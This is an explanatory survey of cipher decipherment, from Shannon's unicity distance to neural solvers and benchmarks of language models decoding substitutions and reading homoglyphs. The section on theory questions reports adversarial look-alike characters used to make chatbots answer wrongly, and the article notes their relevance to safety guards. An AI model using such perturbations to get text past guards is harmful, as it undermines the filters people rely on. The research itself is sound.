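| 10 | about 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 28 | about 0.4 |
| 30 | about 0.005 |

A string of random letters, such as a good password, has no redundancy, so after substitution it has no unique solution, however long it is.

### What the 28 letters do and do not mean

The unicity distance is an average, so some texts of 28 letters still have several sensible readings, and some shorter ones have only one. Shannon worked through a Caesar example using text picked at random from a book, starting partway through the word "increases", so that it began "creases to". He used tables of letter frequencies to calculate how probable each of the 26 readings was. After three letters, four readings were still fairly likely. After four letters, two remained, the correct "crea" at 37% and the incorrect "pern" at 63%. The fifth letter settled it. The formula's answer of under two letters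 is too low here partly because the figure of 3.2 bits per letter describes long texts. The first letters of a passage have little or no text before them to make them predictable, so they contribute less.

The result also depends on the estimate of redundancy. In later experiments, which *Revisiting Unicity Distance* cites, Shannon estimated that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per letter for a reader who knows the previous hundred letters. That would lower the unicity distance of a general substitution to between 22 and 26 letters. In 1949 he had used a smaller redundancy, about 2.3 bits per letter, which should have given 38 letters. He got "about 30 letters" because he took the base-10 logarithm of 26! as 20, when it is nearly 27. A more careful calculation in the same work, which allows for the part of the key that a short message never uses, gave 27 letters. Shannon also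 checked actual ciphers and found that there was nearly always a single solution with 30 letters, while it was usually easy to find several with 20.

The formula counts keys, but most readers only want the message. "Tea is at four." contains nine different letters, so the substitutes for the other 17 don't affect it. The 17! ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁴ keys with the same substitutes for those nine letters all decode it to the same sentence. Counting them as different solutions makes the cipher look more secure than it is.

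*Revisiting Unicity Distance* tested every passage of a given length from six well-known English novels, with spaces and punctuation removed. A passage counted as identifiable if no other passage had the same pattern of repeated letters. At 18 letters, ten fewer than the classical estimate, 99.2% of the 2.77 million distinct passages were identifiable. A reader could therefore be sure of the plaintext without being sure of the key, because an 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, and so at least 8! = 40,320 keys fit it.

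That reader has a great advantage in knowing that the passage comes from one of six books. If each English letter carries 1.5 bits, there are about 2²⁷ (134 million) sensible strings of 18 letters, nearly fifty times as many as the novels supply. Artificial passages generated from public tables of English letter sequences gave similar results, so the finding is probably not peculiar to these novels. But those simulations used only as many candidates as the novels supplied. For a message that could be about anything, Shannon's range of 20 to 30 letters seems a safer guide.

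Uniqueness also doesn't determine how much work it takes to find the solution. A machine testing a million keys per second would need about 6 trillion years to try half of the 26! keys. (Shannon gave 3 trillion, having taken 26! to be half its true value.) Nobody solves these ciphers that way, because a solver can test part of a key without knowing the rest. If each test ruled out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Shannon thought the crucial weakness of most ciphers was that they could be solved this way, piece by piece. Just beyond the unicity distance, the single solution takes a lot of work to isolate, but the work drops quickly as the message gets longer.

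### Searching for the key

Frequency analysis, the oldest method, relies on some letters being much more common than others. The most frequent letter in a long English ciphertext probably stands for e. This is less reliable for short messages. In "Icx fw xi dqez." the most frequent letters are x and i, which stand for a and t, while the letter that stands for e occurs only once. A human solver therefore also looks at doubled letters, short words and which letters appear next to each other, and drops a guess when it leads to nonsense elsewhere. Substitution changes the letters but not how uneven their frequencies are. The index of coincidence, a statistic used to detect encoded text, measures this unevenness.

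Computer programs combine such clues into a score. A trigram model, built by counting sequences of three letters in ordinary text, estimates the probability of each letter given the two before it. If a key turns the ciphertext into x₁x₂x₃…, its score is

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁x₂) + log P(x₄ | x₂x₃) + …

Keys that produce common letter sequences score higher. The solver that Hauer and colleagues used looks for a high score by a method called hill climbing:

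1. Start from a random key and score the text it gives.
2. Make many altered versions of the key by rearranging some of its entries, and score each.
3. Move to the version that improves the score most.
4. Repeat this for 4,000 rounds, with 90 restarts from new random keys, and return the best text found.

The restarts matter because the search can get stuck at a key that no small change improves, even though a quite different key would score higher. Another method, simulated annealing, deals with this by sometimes accepting a worse key. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi, 2026) reviews these methods and lists the 2023 decipherment of a set of letters by Mary, Queen of Scots, among the successes of simulated annealing.

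A solver can get most of the text right while recovering much less of the key, because common letters are easier to identify and make up more of the message. Hauer and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for the text and the key.

A search returns its best-scoring text even when no correct solution exists. The Dorabella cipher is a note of 87 symbols that the composer Edward Elgar sent to a friend in 1897. That is three times the unicity distance, so if the note were ordinary English under a simple substitution, it should have one solution, and a program like this one should have a good chance of finding it. More than a century of failure suggests that Elgar used some other system or irregular spelling, or that the modern transcriptions contain mistakes. Hauer and colleagues tried scoring keys with a model of chant melodies instead of English. The program produced a melody, parts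 of which sounded plausible, and they turned it into a composition without claiming to have solved the cipher. Shannon suggested trusting a proposed solution only if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance of the system that supposedly produced it. Systems with many adjustable parts have large key spaces, so they need much longer texts.

### From search to neural networks

Unlike hill climbing, which alters a complete key, beam search builds a key one symbol at a time. It assigns a plaintext letter to a ciphertext symbol, scores the partly decoded text, and moves on to the next symbol. The number of partial keys would soon become unmanageable, so the program keeps only a fixed number of the best ones, called the beam. If the correct key drops out of the beam, the search cannot recover it. A wider beam reduces this risk but takes longer. Nuhn and colleagues developed a version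 for substitution ciphers in 2013. According to *ALICE*, it ran for hours and got between 2.6% and 27.4% of symbols wrong, depending on the texts.

In 2018, Kambhatla and colleagues kept the beam search but scored candidates with a neural language model, which predicts each character from the text before it, instead of counts of letter sequences. Their beams held up to 100,000 candidates.

In *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?*, Aldarrab and May used a network that deciphers text without explicitly searching for a key. It treats decipherment much like translation, reading the ciphertext and writing the plaintext one character at a time. A network normally learns a fixed representation of each letter, but a ciphertext letter can stand for a different plaintext letter under each key. Aldarrab and May therefore recoded each message by frequency before giving it to the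 network, replacing the most common letter with 1, the next with 2 and so on. A given sentence then produces the same input under every key, except where letters are equally common.

### ALICE

The network in *ALICE* takes the whole ciphertext as input and produces the whole plaintext in a single pass. It is a small transformer, the design behind modern language models, with 85 million parameters in 12 layers. It processes single characters rather than the longer tokens that chatbots use. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

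Unless constrained, a network might decode the same ciphertext letter as t in one word and as r in another. ALICE prevents this by averaging its internal representations of all the occurrences of a letter before it chooses a plaintext letter. It therefore decodes each ciphertext letter the same way throughout the message, but it may still decode two different ciphertext letters as the same plaintext letter. In one test sentence, the standard version of ALICE decoded the symbols for both u and o in "Europe" as u, which no permutation allows.

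A second version, called bijective, rules this out. It uses a square table to score every pairing of a ciphertext character with a plaintext character. During training it adds random noise, then divides each row and each column by its sum in six rounds. Every row and column then adds up to roughly 1, so the table approximates a permutation but stays smooth enough for the usual training methods. To decode a message, the trained network picks the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score, which is an explicit inverse key that a person can read and check. A third version computed new letter representations for every message to address the difficulty Aldarrab and May had pointed out. It did no better than the standard version, so their recoding may be less necessary than it seemed.

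*ALICE* used texts from a collection of 500,000 English quotations. It kept those of 15 to 300 characters, converted them to capitals, trained on 97.5% of them and tested on the rest. The program encrypted each training text with a random key, leaving spaces and punctuation unchanged. The table gives the symbol error rates on the test texts, with ranges from the 16th to the 84th percentile, which cover about two thirds of the messages.

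| Characters in the message | Standard version, median | Standard version, range | Bijective version, median | Bijective version, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32 | 5.88% | 0–29.29% | 7.14% | 0–39.05% |
| 32–64 | 0% | 0–4.88% | 0% | 0–5.66% |
| 64–128 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–0.89% |
| Over 128 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On messages below 30 characters, the standard version often makes five or more errors. By about 75 characters, it makes at most one error in more than 90% of messages, and from about 150 characters it makes none in roughly 95%. *ALICE* links the poor results on very short messages to the unicity distance. The comparison is only approximate, since these lengths include spaces and punctuation, and spaces help a solver by showing where words begin and end.

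A short text may not repeat enough letters to identify every substitution, as one of the network's mistakes shows. Given an encrypted "Simplicity saves strength.", it answered "Simplicity soues strength." The letters a and v each occur once in the original sentence, and o and u do not occur at all, so the wrong answer has the same pattern of repeated letters and can be ruled out only because "soues" is not a word.

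*ALICE* also compares its average error rates with those of earlier programs:

| Program | Under 128 characters | Over 128 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuhn and colleagues, 2013 | 22.00% | 0.00% |
| Kambhatla and colleagues, 2018 | 10.89% | 0.00% |
| Aldarrab and May | 7.68% | 0.00% |
| *ALICE*, standard | 1.09% | 0.06% |
| *ALICE*, bijective | 1.27% | 0.06% |

The improvement on short messages is large, but *ALICE* does not say that all the programs decoded the same texts, and an average for messages "under 128 characters" depends heavily on how many are very short. Quotations may also be easier to decode than other text. The same saying often circulates in several wordings, and the cleaning steps that *ALICE* lists do not include removing near-duplicates, so the network may have been trained on slightly different versions of some test sentences. On long messages, the older programs have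 slightly lower error rates. *ALICE* attributes its remaining errors there to typing mistakes and similar faults in the quotations.

In a separate experiment, *ALICE* tested whether the network had learned to solve ciphers or had only memorised keys. It varied the number of different keys used in training from 10 to 10,000, kept the number of training examples the same, and tested the networks on random keys from all 26! possibilities. With 1,000 training keys, the network still did poorly on new ones. With 1,500, it reached high accuracy, although these were only about 4 in every 10²⁴ possible keys. Training errors fell faster in the networks trained on too few keys, which suggests memorisation. Training on 1,500 keys may be enough because each ciphertext letter then stands for each plaintext letter in nearly 60 of the keys on average, so a fixed reading of any letter is nearly always wrong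 and the network has to use the rest of the message.

Decoding from the intermediate layers gives some idea of how it does this. The early layers mostly get the letter frequencies right, and the later ones form words. In one message, the bijective version produced "icprinption" for "imagination" at the seventh layer, "icarination" at the eighth, "iralination" at the ninth and the correct word at the tenth. This resembles how people solve such puzzles, but the similar order does not prove that the reasoning is the same.

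A version of ALICE trained on seven languages decoded 256 characters of the Borg cipher, a seventeenth-century Latin manuscript, with an average error rate of 2.80%, without being given the language. The rate varied between 0% and 6.25% over 100 runs that differed only in how the program numbered the cipher's symbols. The numbering should make no difference, since Shannon showed that every key of a simple substitution poses the same problem to the solver. The network has therefore learned a method that works for new keys, but it still handles some keys better than others.

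Decoding without a search is also faster. The standard version decodes about 5,400 letters per second on one core of an ordinary server processor.

### Short homophonic texts and a shared key

Bruton and colleagues obtained near-perfect results on texts of only 50 characters, even though their cipher should be harder. They took English and Swedish texts from 1500 to 1899, removed the spaces and punctuation, and replaced each letter with one of several numerical codes. Their network is an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence step by step, with an attention mechanism that lets it draw on any part of the text. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted letters that are correct with the share of true letters the network finds. When they divided the set of 50-character texts into five parts and tested on each part in turn, the average F1 was at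 least 0.999 in both languages, even with simulated copying errors.

All these texts drew on a shared pool of codes. If the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4 belonged to the letter a, one key might use the first three and another the last three, but none of them ever stood for a different letter. The network could therefore learn during training which letter each code stood for, and decode a new text by looking up each code. This meant that neither the unicity distance nor the length of the text mattered much, and the scores for 50 and 1,000 characters were almost the same. On texts with keys from outside the pool, F1 never rose above 0.08.

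Bruton and colleagues present this failure as useful. Historical writers often reused parts of one large key, and a network trained on a known key can show whether a newly found letter belongs with that key. But the scores are not evidence that neural networks can solve short homophonic ciphers without the key, because these networks had learned it in training. A language model may likewise have learned an encoding that is common on the internet. If it saw the same fixed table often enough in training, it can decode a single word that would be far too short to solve without knowing the table.

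## How language models read text with look-alike characters

A language model's input doesn't include the table of look-alikes that a decoder uses, so the model has no direct information that Cyrillic о resembles Latin o. Models can still understand most English text with a few swapped letters, but they do much worse on heavily styled characters. The evidence is indirect because the main studies score answers to questions, not the recovered text. A model can answer correctly without identifying every letter, or read a question perfectly and still get it wrong.

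### What one Cyrillic letter does to a word

Most language models use a subword tokeniser, which splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary by running an algorithm, most commonly byte-pair encoding, over a large sample of text. Byte-pair encoding starts from small units such as single bytes. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The model learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Two tokens that look the same on screen get similar embeddings only if the model learns from its training text to treat them alike.

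A vocabulary built this way rarely covers all of Unicode, so many tokenisers add byte fallback. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, represents each character as one to four bytes. A tokeniser with byte fallback has a token for each of the 256 possible byte values, so it can spell out any character. Without byte fallback, a tokeniser has to skip an unfamiliar character or replace it with a general "unknown" token, and the model can't tell which character the text contained.

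GPT-2's tokeniser, which OpenAI released in 2019, treats the word "four" in "Tea is at four." as one token, together with the space before it. A single Cyrillic о breaks the word into three tokens:

| | With Latin o | With Cyrillic о |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in GPT-2, with the space | " four" | " f", "о", "ur" |
| Bytes of the word alone | 66 6F 75 72 | 66 D0 BE 75 72 |

When a Cyrillic look-alike replaces a letter in "four", a person sees no change, but the tokeniser splits the word into three pieces. Its vocabulary has no token that combines the Cyrillic letter with its Latin neighbours, because they almost never appear together in English text. Each piece is common in other words, but the three rarely if ever appeared in this order in the model's training text. The model also no longer receives the token " four", whose embedding it learned from many mentions of the number.

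Characters outside the common alphabets can split into even more tokens. The mathematical bold 𝐈 takes four bytes (F0 9D 90 88), so a tokeniser without a token for it may need up to four tokens for one letter.

### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Ordinary models differ in their training data, design and tokenisers, so comparing them doesn't show what the tokeniser contributes. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers. Each has about a billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi web text. The tokenisers come from well-known models such as GPT-4o and Qwen 3, but the fourteen models are far smaller and weaker than the current versions of those systems.

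The main test has 40 easy questions, such as which city is the capital of France, with a few possible answers each. Native speakers wrote altered versions, some of which replace Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes. Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy on plain text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on plain text.

The models averaged 95% on the plain English questions, so a drop of 0.11 means their average fell to about 85%. The table gives the results for eight of the tokenisers and the average for all fourteen.

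| Tokeniser | Normalisation | Drop with homoglyphs | Drop with Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | NFKC | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Phi-3 | none | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Comma | none | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| ByT5 | none | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| TokenMonster | NFD | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | NFC | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | none | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Aya | NFC | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Average of all fourteen | | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The summary figures in *TokSuite* also include an average drop of 0.15 for a broader category of English noise, which the paper describes as covering homoglyphs, typing errors, scanning errors and bad spacing. The separate figure of 0.11 is a better guide to look-alikes because it excludes errors that destroy letters.

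Small differences between tokenisers mean little in a test of this size. If each of the 40 questions had one homoglyph version, one more wrong answer would increase the drop by about 0.026, and Phi-3 and ByT5 would differ by roughly one question. Aya's result corresponds to about eleven questions, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

Styled text, such as letters inside circles, reduced accuracy far more. A drop of 0.53 takes the average accuracy from 95% to about 45%, which is still better than guessing among four answers. The exception was XGLM, whose tokeniser applies NFKC and so removes most of the styling before the model receives the text. The drawback is that the model can neither recognise nor produce such styling.

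NFKC can't explain XGLM's good result on homoglyphs, however, because it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, and Phi-3 had the same drop of 0.03 without any normalisation. *TokSuite* does not explain why the drops range from 0.03 to 0.28. The tokenisers differ in vocabulary, algorithm and rules for splitting text, and Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute the results to any one of these differences.

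### Bytes compared with subwords

ByT5's tokeniser has no learned vocabulary. It passes text to the model byte by byte, so it never needs a fallback. In theory this should help with look-alikes. Replacing the o in "four" with a Cyrillic о changes one byte into two and leaves the bytes for f, u and r unchanged, whereas GPT-2's tokeniser can no longer use its single token for the whole word.

ByT5's measured advantage on homoglyphs was small. Its drop of 0.06 was about half the average, but three subword tokenisers had slightly smaller drops, and on Unicode styling ByT5 was exactly average. It did best on English spelling errors, where its drop was 0.04 against an average of 0.11. A misspelling keeps most of a word's bytes and uses only familiar ones, whereas a styled letter replaces one common byte with three or four that hardly occur in English, and reading text byte by byte doesn't reveal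 what they stand for.

Because ByT5 splits text into bytes, it also uses more tokens, averaging 4.4 per English word, while the other thirteen tokenisers average between 1.1 and 1.8. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so ByT5's model was trained on only 100 gigabytes of text and XGLM's on 477. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, the pattern of robustness stayed much the same.

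TokenMonster had the best average across all kinds of change, 0.17 compared with 0.24 for the whole group, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes from English text alone. Its algorithm limits how many ways a word can be split, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result. But it was the weakest of the fourteen on plain text, so a developer would not choose it for robustness alone.

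Making the model bigger helped only a little. Three models with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more than size, though they note noise as an exception.

A more radical option is to give the model a picture of the text. A Cyrillic о and a Latin o then produce nearly the same pixels, so the model gets much the same input as a human reader. *See the Text* (2025) tested both kinds of input with shuffled letters, spelling noise and changes to whole words, and found consistently higher similarity scores for text in images. These tests did not involve homoglyphs. Without extra training, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored lower on a set of trivia questions when it read them as images (53.5) than when it read them as text (58.9).

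### How much damage the splitting does

Splitting a word into odd pieces might confuse a model even if every letter were correct. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately from the effect of wrong characters, using models from the DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren.

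The first test left the text intact and changed only how it was split into tokens. When every character became its own token, the share of problems solved fell from 94.1% to 91.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. When each word was split at a random point, both models lost less than one percentage point. Unusual tokens therefore do little harm on their own, at least to models of this size. With look-alikes, the larger difficulty is probably working out which letter the strange character stands for.

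The rest of the study altered the text itself in three ways:

- Typos: each selected word loses a letter, has another replaced, has two neighbouring letters swapped and gains a random letter. In one example, "world" becomes "w0adl".
- Shuffling: the letters of each selected word appear in random order, as in "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi" for "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber".
- Invisible characters: one, two or three variation selectors, which normally adjust how a symbol looks, follow every visible character.

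None of these is a cross-script homoglyph. The typos include swaps for a character that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, but the same word also has three other errors. Like homoglyphs, invisible characters go unnoticed by a person, but they are added to the text without replacing any of its letters.

The table shows how accurately Qwen3-30B answered without a separate reasoning stage for the two visible kinds of damage. It scored 94.1% on undamaged text.

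| Share of words affected | Typos | Shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.2% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 40.7% |

With one invisible character after each visible one, accuracy was 43.4%. It fell to 4.7% with two and 2.6% with three. Letting the model reason at length first raised accuracy with one invisible character to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, scored only 10.0% on the same test. Within the Qwen3 family, however, larger models consistently did better.

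Shuffling did less harm than typos, even though it makes text much harder for people to read. Shuffling keeps all the letters of a word, while typos remove some and add others. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues) had already found that GPT-4 could restore scrambled sentences almost perfectly. Homoglyphs also preserve the identity of each letter if the model knows what each substitute stands for, but otherwise the letter is effectively missing.

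Accuracy also depended on the variety of the added characters. In one comparison, it was 67.1% when the same invisible character appeared throughout and 2.2% when the characters came from the full set of 256. By analogy, a text that always uses the same Cyrillic а should be easier to read than one that uses a different look-alike each time, though Zhuo and colleagues did not test this.

### How models recover the words

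A model could recover damaged text by writing out a clean copy and then answering that. Zhuo and colleagues looked for such copies in Qwen3-30B's answers to problems that had one invisible character inserted after each visible one. About two thirds of the answers contained a copy, whether or not the copy was correct. Of the answers with a copy, 49.6% reached the right solution, compared with 33% of the rest.

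This could simply mean that the model copies out the problems it already understands. Prompting it to copy gives better evidence. When the model was told that the text contained meaningless invisible characters and was asked to remove them, it included a copy in nearly every answer, and its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%. One worked example raised accuracy to 78.8%. Because the instructions also included what was wrong with the text, the gain may not come from copying alone.

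The effect was smaller when 30% of the words were shuffled. Accuracy was 76.0% when the prompt required a clean copy and 68.8% when it forbade one, so the model must do most of the recovery before it writes anything. The copies also support this, since Qwen3-30B wrote whole words straight away instead of assembling them letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use, gave little weight to the invisible characters. This is consistent with an internal filter, but they did not switch these heads off to test whether recovery depends on them.

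### Theory questions with look-alikes

To discourage students from pasting their homework into chatbots, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues first tried putting look-alike characters into standard questions (*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, 2026). This usually didn't work. ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer a well-known question about irrational numbers after look-alikes had replaced nearly all of its characters, by which point people found it hard to read.

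Some look-alikes did cause the models to answer wrongly, especially when Alexander and colleagues also reworded the questions. They collected 164 questions from a discrete mathematics course and tested the 69 that contained no pictures. They report getting wrong answers to all 69, after an average of 1.5 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Gemini.

Alexander and colleagues kept trying until a model went wrong, which took up to twelve attempts, so their result is not a failure rate of 100%. They also give no results for the reworded questions in ordinary characters. The smallest number of altered characters was zero for both models, so at least one question apparently caused an error with no look-alike in it. They do not name the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which makes the test hard to repeat.

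The individual mistakes are more informative than the total. In a classic water-measuring puzzle with an eight-gallon jug, Alexander and colleagues replaced the 8 with a character that a person would read as a 6, and Gemini still solved the puzzle for eight gallons. In another case, ChatGPT noted that some symbols seemed not to have displayed properly, but then solved the textbook version of the problem. Both models also filled in a missing word in the question about irrational numbers without being asked.

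In each case the model produced a sensible question that differed from the one on the page. If the puzzle had still said eight gallons, the model would have appeared to read it correctly. Alexander and colleagues attribute this behaviour to memory of textbook problems. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so some of the models that Zhuo and colleagues tested may also have recognised a damaged problem instead of reading it.

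### Measurements on newer models

There appear to be no published tests of how well the leading models of 2026 read look-alikes. The theory questions come closest, but the model versions were not reported, so the results can't be tied to those models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with simulated keyboard errors and to 56.9% with another kind of typo. Added filler words made almost no difference. This shows that character errors can still reduce the accuracy of a small model from this year, but the errors were typos rather than homoglyphs, and a nine-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier.

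*Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model lost 57% of its correct answers when Cyrillic look-alikes replaced every letter that has one, a much worse result than those for homoglyphs in *TokSuite*. The harm therefore seems to depend heavily on how much of the text is changed, so a single average such as 0.11 should not be applied to heavily altered text.

### Exposure or context

Models could plausibly read look-alikes in two ways. They could learn that Cyrillic о often stands for o from the spam, badly scanned pages and lists of confusable characters in web text. They could also infer the missing letter from context. In "Tea is at f?ur." only one letter makes sense, so a model could supply it without having learned anything about the character in its place.

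The good results in *TokSuite* give some support to the idea that models use context to read disguised words. None of the five training languages uses Cyrillic, so the models had probably seen few mixed-script words, yet the average drop was small. A question about the capital of France also remains easy to answer if one word is unclear. Zhuo and colleagues found some evidence that context helps. When they began each problem with a background passage that was no help in solving it, accuracy with 30% typos rose from 48% to about 60%. But with every word shuffled, reported accuracy fell from 41% to about 1% when the passage was added, and they do not explain why.

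Context alone can't explain how models read look-alike characters. If it were enough, the choice of look-alike should matter little, but Alexander and colleagues found that models recognised some and not others. The most informative failures involved digits in puzzles that made sense with either 6 or 8, so the surrounding words could not show which was meant.

An experiment could separate the explanations by asking a model to rewrite short texts in ordinary Latin letters and scoring each answer by exact match. Half of the texts would contain a look-alike, and the other half would contain a character from the same alphabet that doesn't resemble the Latin letter it replaces, such as Cyrillic ж. Like the Cyrillic look-alikes, ж takes two bytes, which keeps the comparison fairly even.

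| Text | With look-alike о | With unrelated ж |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | "Tea is at fоur." Exposure or context could restore the o. | "Tea is at fжur." Only context could restore it. |
| Random letters | "kоvum" Only exposure could restore it. | "kжvum" Neither could, beyond guessing. |

If models did equally well on both versions of the sentence and failed on both random strings, they would be relying entirely on context. Success on "kоvum" would suggest that they had learned from mixed-alphabet text in training. A second experiment could test this directly by training small models, as in *TokSuite*, with and without such text in their training data.

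If models can read look-alikes mainly because they saw them in training, developers can improve a guard by adding such examples to its training data, although unfamiliar characters may still get through. If models mainly infer the words from context, a guard should cope with new look-alikes in ordinary sentences but remain unreliable on names, numbers and codes, which the surrounding words don't determine.

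## How accurately language models decode letter substitutions

In a letter substitution, the replacement letters look nothing like the originals, so a model needs a rule to recover each original letter. The best model in tests from 2024 decoded nearly every text under a simple alphabet shift, but almost none when the shift changed from one letter to the next. Scores also depend on how much the prompt reveals about the cipher, which differs between studies. There seem to be no comparable benchmark results for the models of 2026, only individual cases. One is a French military letter from 1809 that had no complete published reading until this autumn.

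### Four test conditions

A model may have to decode a message under any of these conditions:

- The prompt contains the key, and the model only has to apply it.
- The prompt contains worked examples, which are pairs of plaintext and ciphertext made with the same key. The model has to infer the key from them.
- The prompt contains only the ciphertext, so the model has to find both the method and the key.
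- The model can write and run a program, with or without any other help.

Under Shannon's key, "Tea is at four." becomes "Icx fw xi dqez." A model with the key needs eleven look-ups to decode it, one per letter. If the prompt instead has one worked example, in which "Our aunt eats figs." becomes "Qez xemi cxiw dftw.", the answer is just as certain, because the example shows the substitutes for all nine different letters in the message. If the example had ended in "eggs", it would not show what the ciphertext letter d stands for, and "dqez" could be "four" or "hour". With the ciphertext alone, "Tea is at work." also fits.

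Familiar ciphers make the ciphertext-only condition much easier. Rot13, for instance, always moves letters 13 places, so a model that recognises it already has the key. A high score on Rot13 therefore doesn't show that a model could find an unknown key among the 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys.

### Why a program with the key makes no mistakes

A program decodes a substitution by looking up each character in the inverse key. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

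```
table = str.maketrans("XGUACDTBFHRSLMQVYZWIEJOKNP", "ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRSTUVWXYZ")
print("ICX FW XI DQEZ.".translate(table))
```

The first line builds a table that pairs each substitute with its original letter. The second applies the table and prints "TEA IS AT FOUR." The computer performs every look-up in the same way, so it decodes a million characters as accurately as ten. A model that decodes without a program predicts its answer one token at a time and can get any of them wrong.

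A model that uses a program to decode the text can still write the substitution table in the wrong direction, miscopy the ciphertext into the program, or "correct" the result when reporting it. Encoding the reported answer again and comparing it with the original ciphertext reveals a copying error but not a wrong key, because encoding with the same wrong key also restores the original ciphertext.

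Without the key, the program has to search for one, and how certain the result can be depends on the length of the message. Neither of the two main benchmarks mentions letting models run code, so their scores probably measure how well models decode without it.

### Scores with three worked examples

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) built the more detailed benchmark, *CipherBank*. They used GPT-4o to help create plaintexts that imitate private records, such as passport details, police reports and bank transactions, and kept 262 after experts removed the unsuitable ones. They encrypted every text with each of nine ciphers, which gave 2,358 problems. Each prompt contains three worked examples, an instruction to think step by step and a new ciphertext to decode. The main score is how often the model's answer matches the plaintext exactly.

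The table shows the results of the two best models on the five ciphers that replace letters without reordering them or doubling their number.

| Cipher | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | Moves every letter 13 places | 83.21% | 59.92% |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet | 75.19% | 79.01% |
| Polybius | Writes each letter as two digits | 72.90% | 79.39% |
| ParityShift | Swaps b with c, d with e, and so on | 58.21% | 12.39% |
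| Vigenère | Changes the shift from character to character | 1.91% | 7.25% |
| Average of all nine ciphers | | 45.14% | 40.59% |

This version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Those scores were far from typical even then. One version of GPT-4o decoded 38.17% of the Rot13 texts and 3.05% of the Atbash texts, and Llama 3.3 70B decoded 2.67% and 0.38%.

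The Vigenère results look surprisingly bad, given that anyone can recover the keyword from a worked example by subtracting the plaintext from the ciphertext. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, the keyword has only three letters, and one of them stands for a shift of zero, so every third character stays the same. But the keyword also advances at spaces and punctuation, while in the textbook version it advances only at letters. A model that follows the textbook version therefore misaligns the keyword after the first space. A model could work out this difference from the examples, but a low score doesn't show whether it failed to find the keyword or found it and applied it in the textbook way.

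Li and colleagues also tried telling the models which algorithm had produced the ciphertext. For Rot13 and Atbash this gives them the key, but for Vigenère they still have to find the keyword. Average scores rose by 31.81 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, by 14.49 for o1-mini, and by only 5.30 for Claude. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that chat models rely on surface patterns and reasoning models on structured inference. But Claude may already have inferred most of the rules from the examples. Its answers were very close to the originals even when inexact, with an average Levenshtein similarity of 0.996 on Atbash.

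Models sometimes wrote a synonym of the correct word, which someone decoding letter by letter would never do, and they often got names wrong. Because many of the remaining errors were not misread letters, Li and colleagues concluded that the models decode part of a text and fill in the rest from its meaning. To test this, they added misspellings, odd punctuation and extra words to the 40 most predictable plaintexts. One altered record contains "Card Numbr" and ends in "765four". Claude's average over six ciphers fell from 59.17% to 25.08%, and o1-mini's from 24.25% to 5.83%. Some of the altered texts were longer, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

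The main test left digits unencrypted. When Li and colleagues also encrypted the digits in records containing sensitive numbers, Claude's average score over five ciphers fell from 64.52% to 25.43%, and GPT-4o's fell from 8.56% to zero. The digits of an account number follow no pattern that a model could use to correct a mistake.

### Scores without examples

Maskey and colleagues gave models only the ciphertext. They encrypted 501 texts under nine schemes, including traditional ciphers and modern encryption, which made 4,509 problems. Most of the texts came from language models and covered subjects from medicine to social media, but some were Shakespearean or in dialect. The table shows the share of exact matches for the schemes that replace letters.

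| Scheme | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, three places | 98% | 66% | 41% |
| Atbash | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Morse code | 96% | 81% | 42% |
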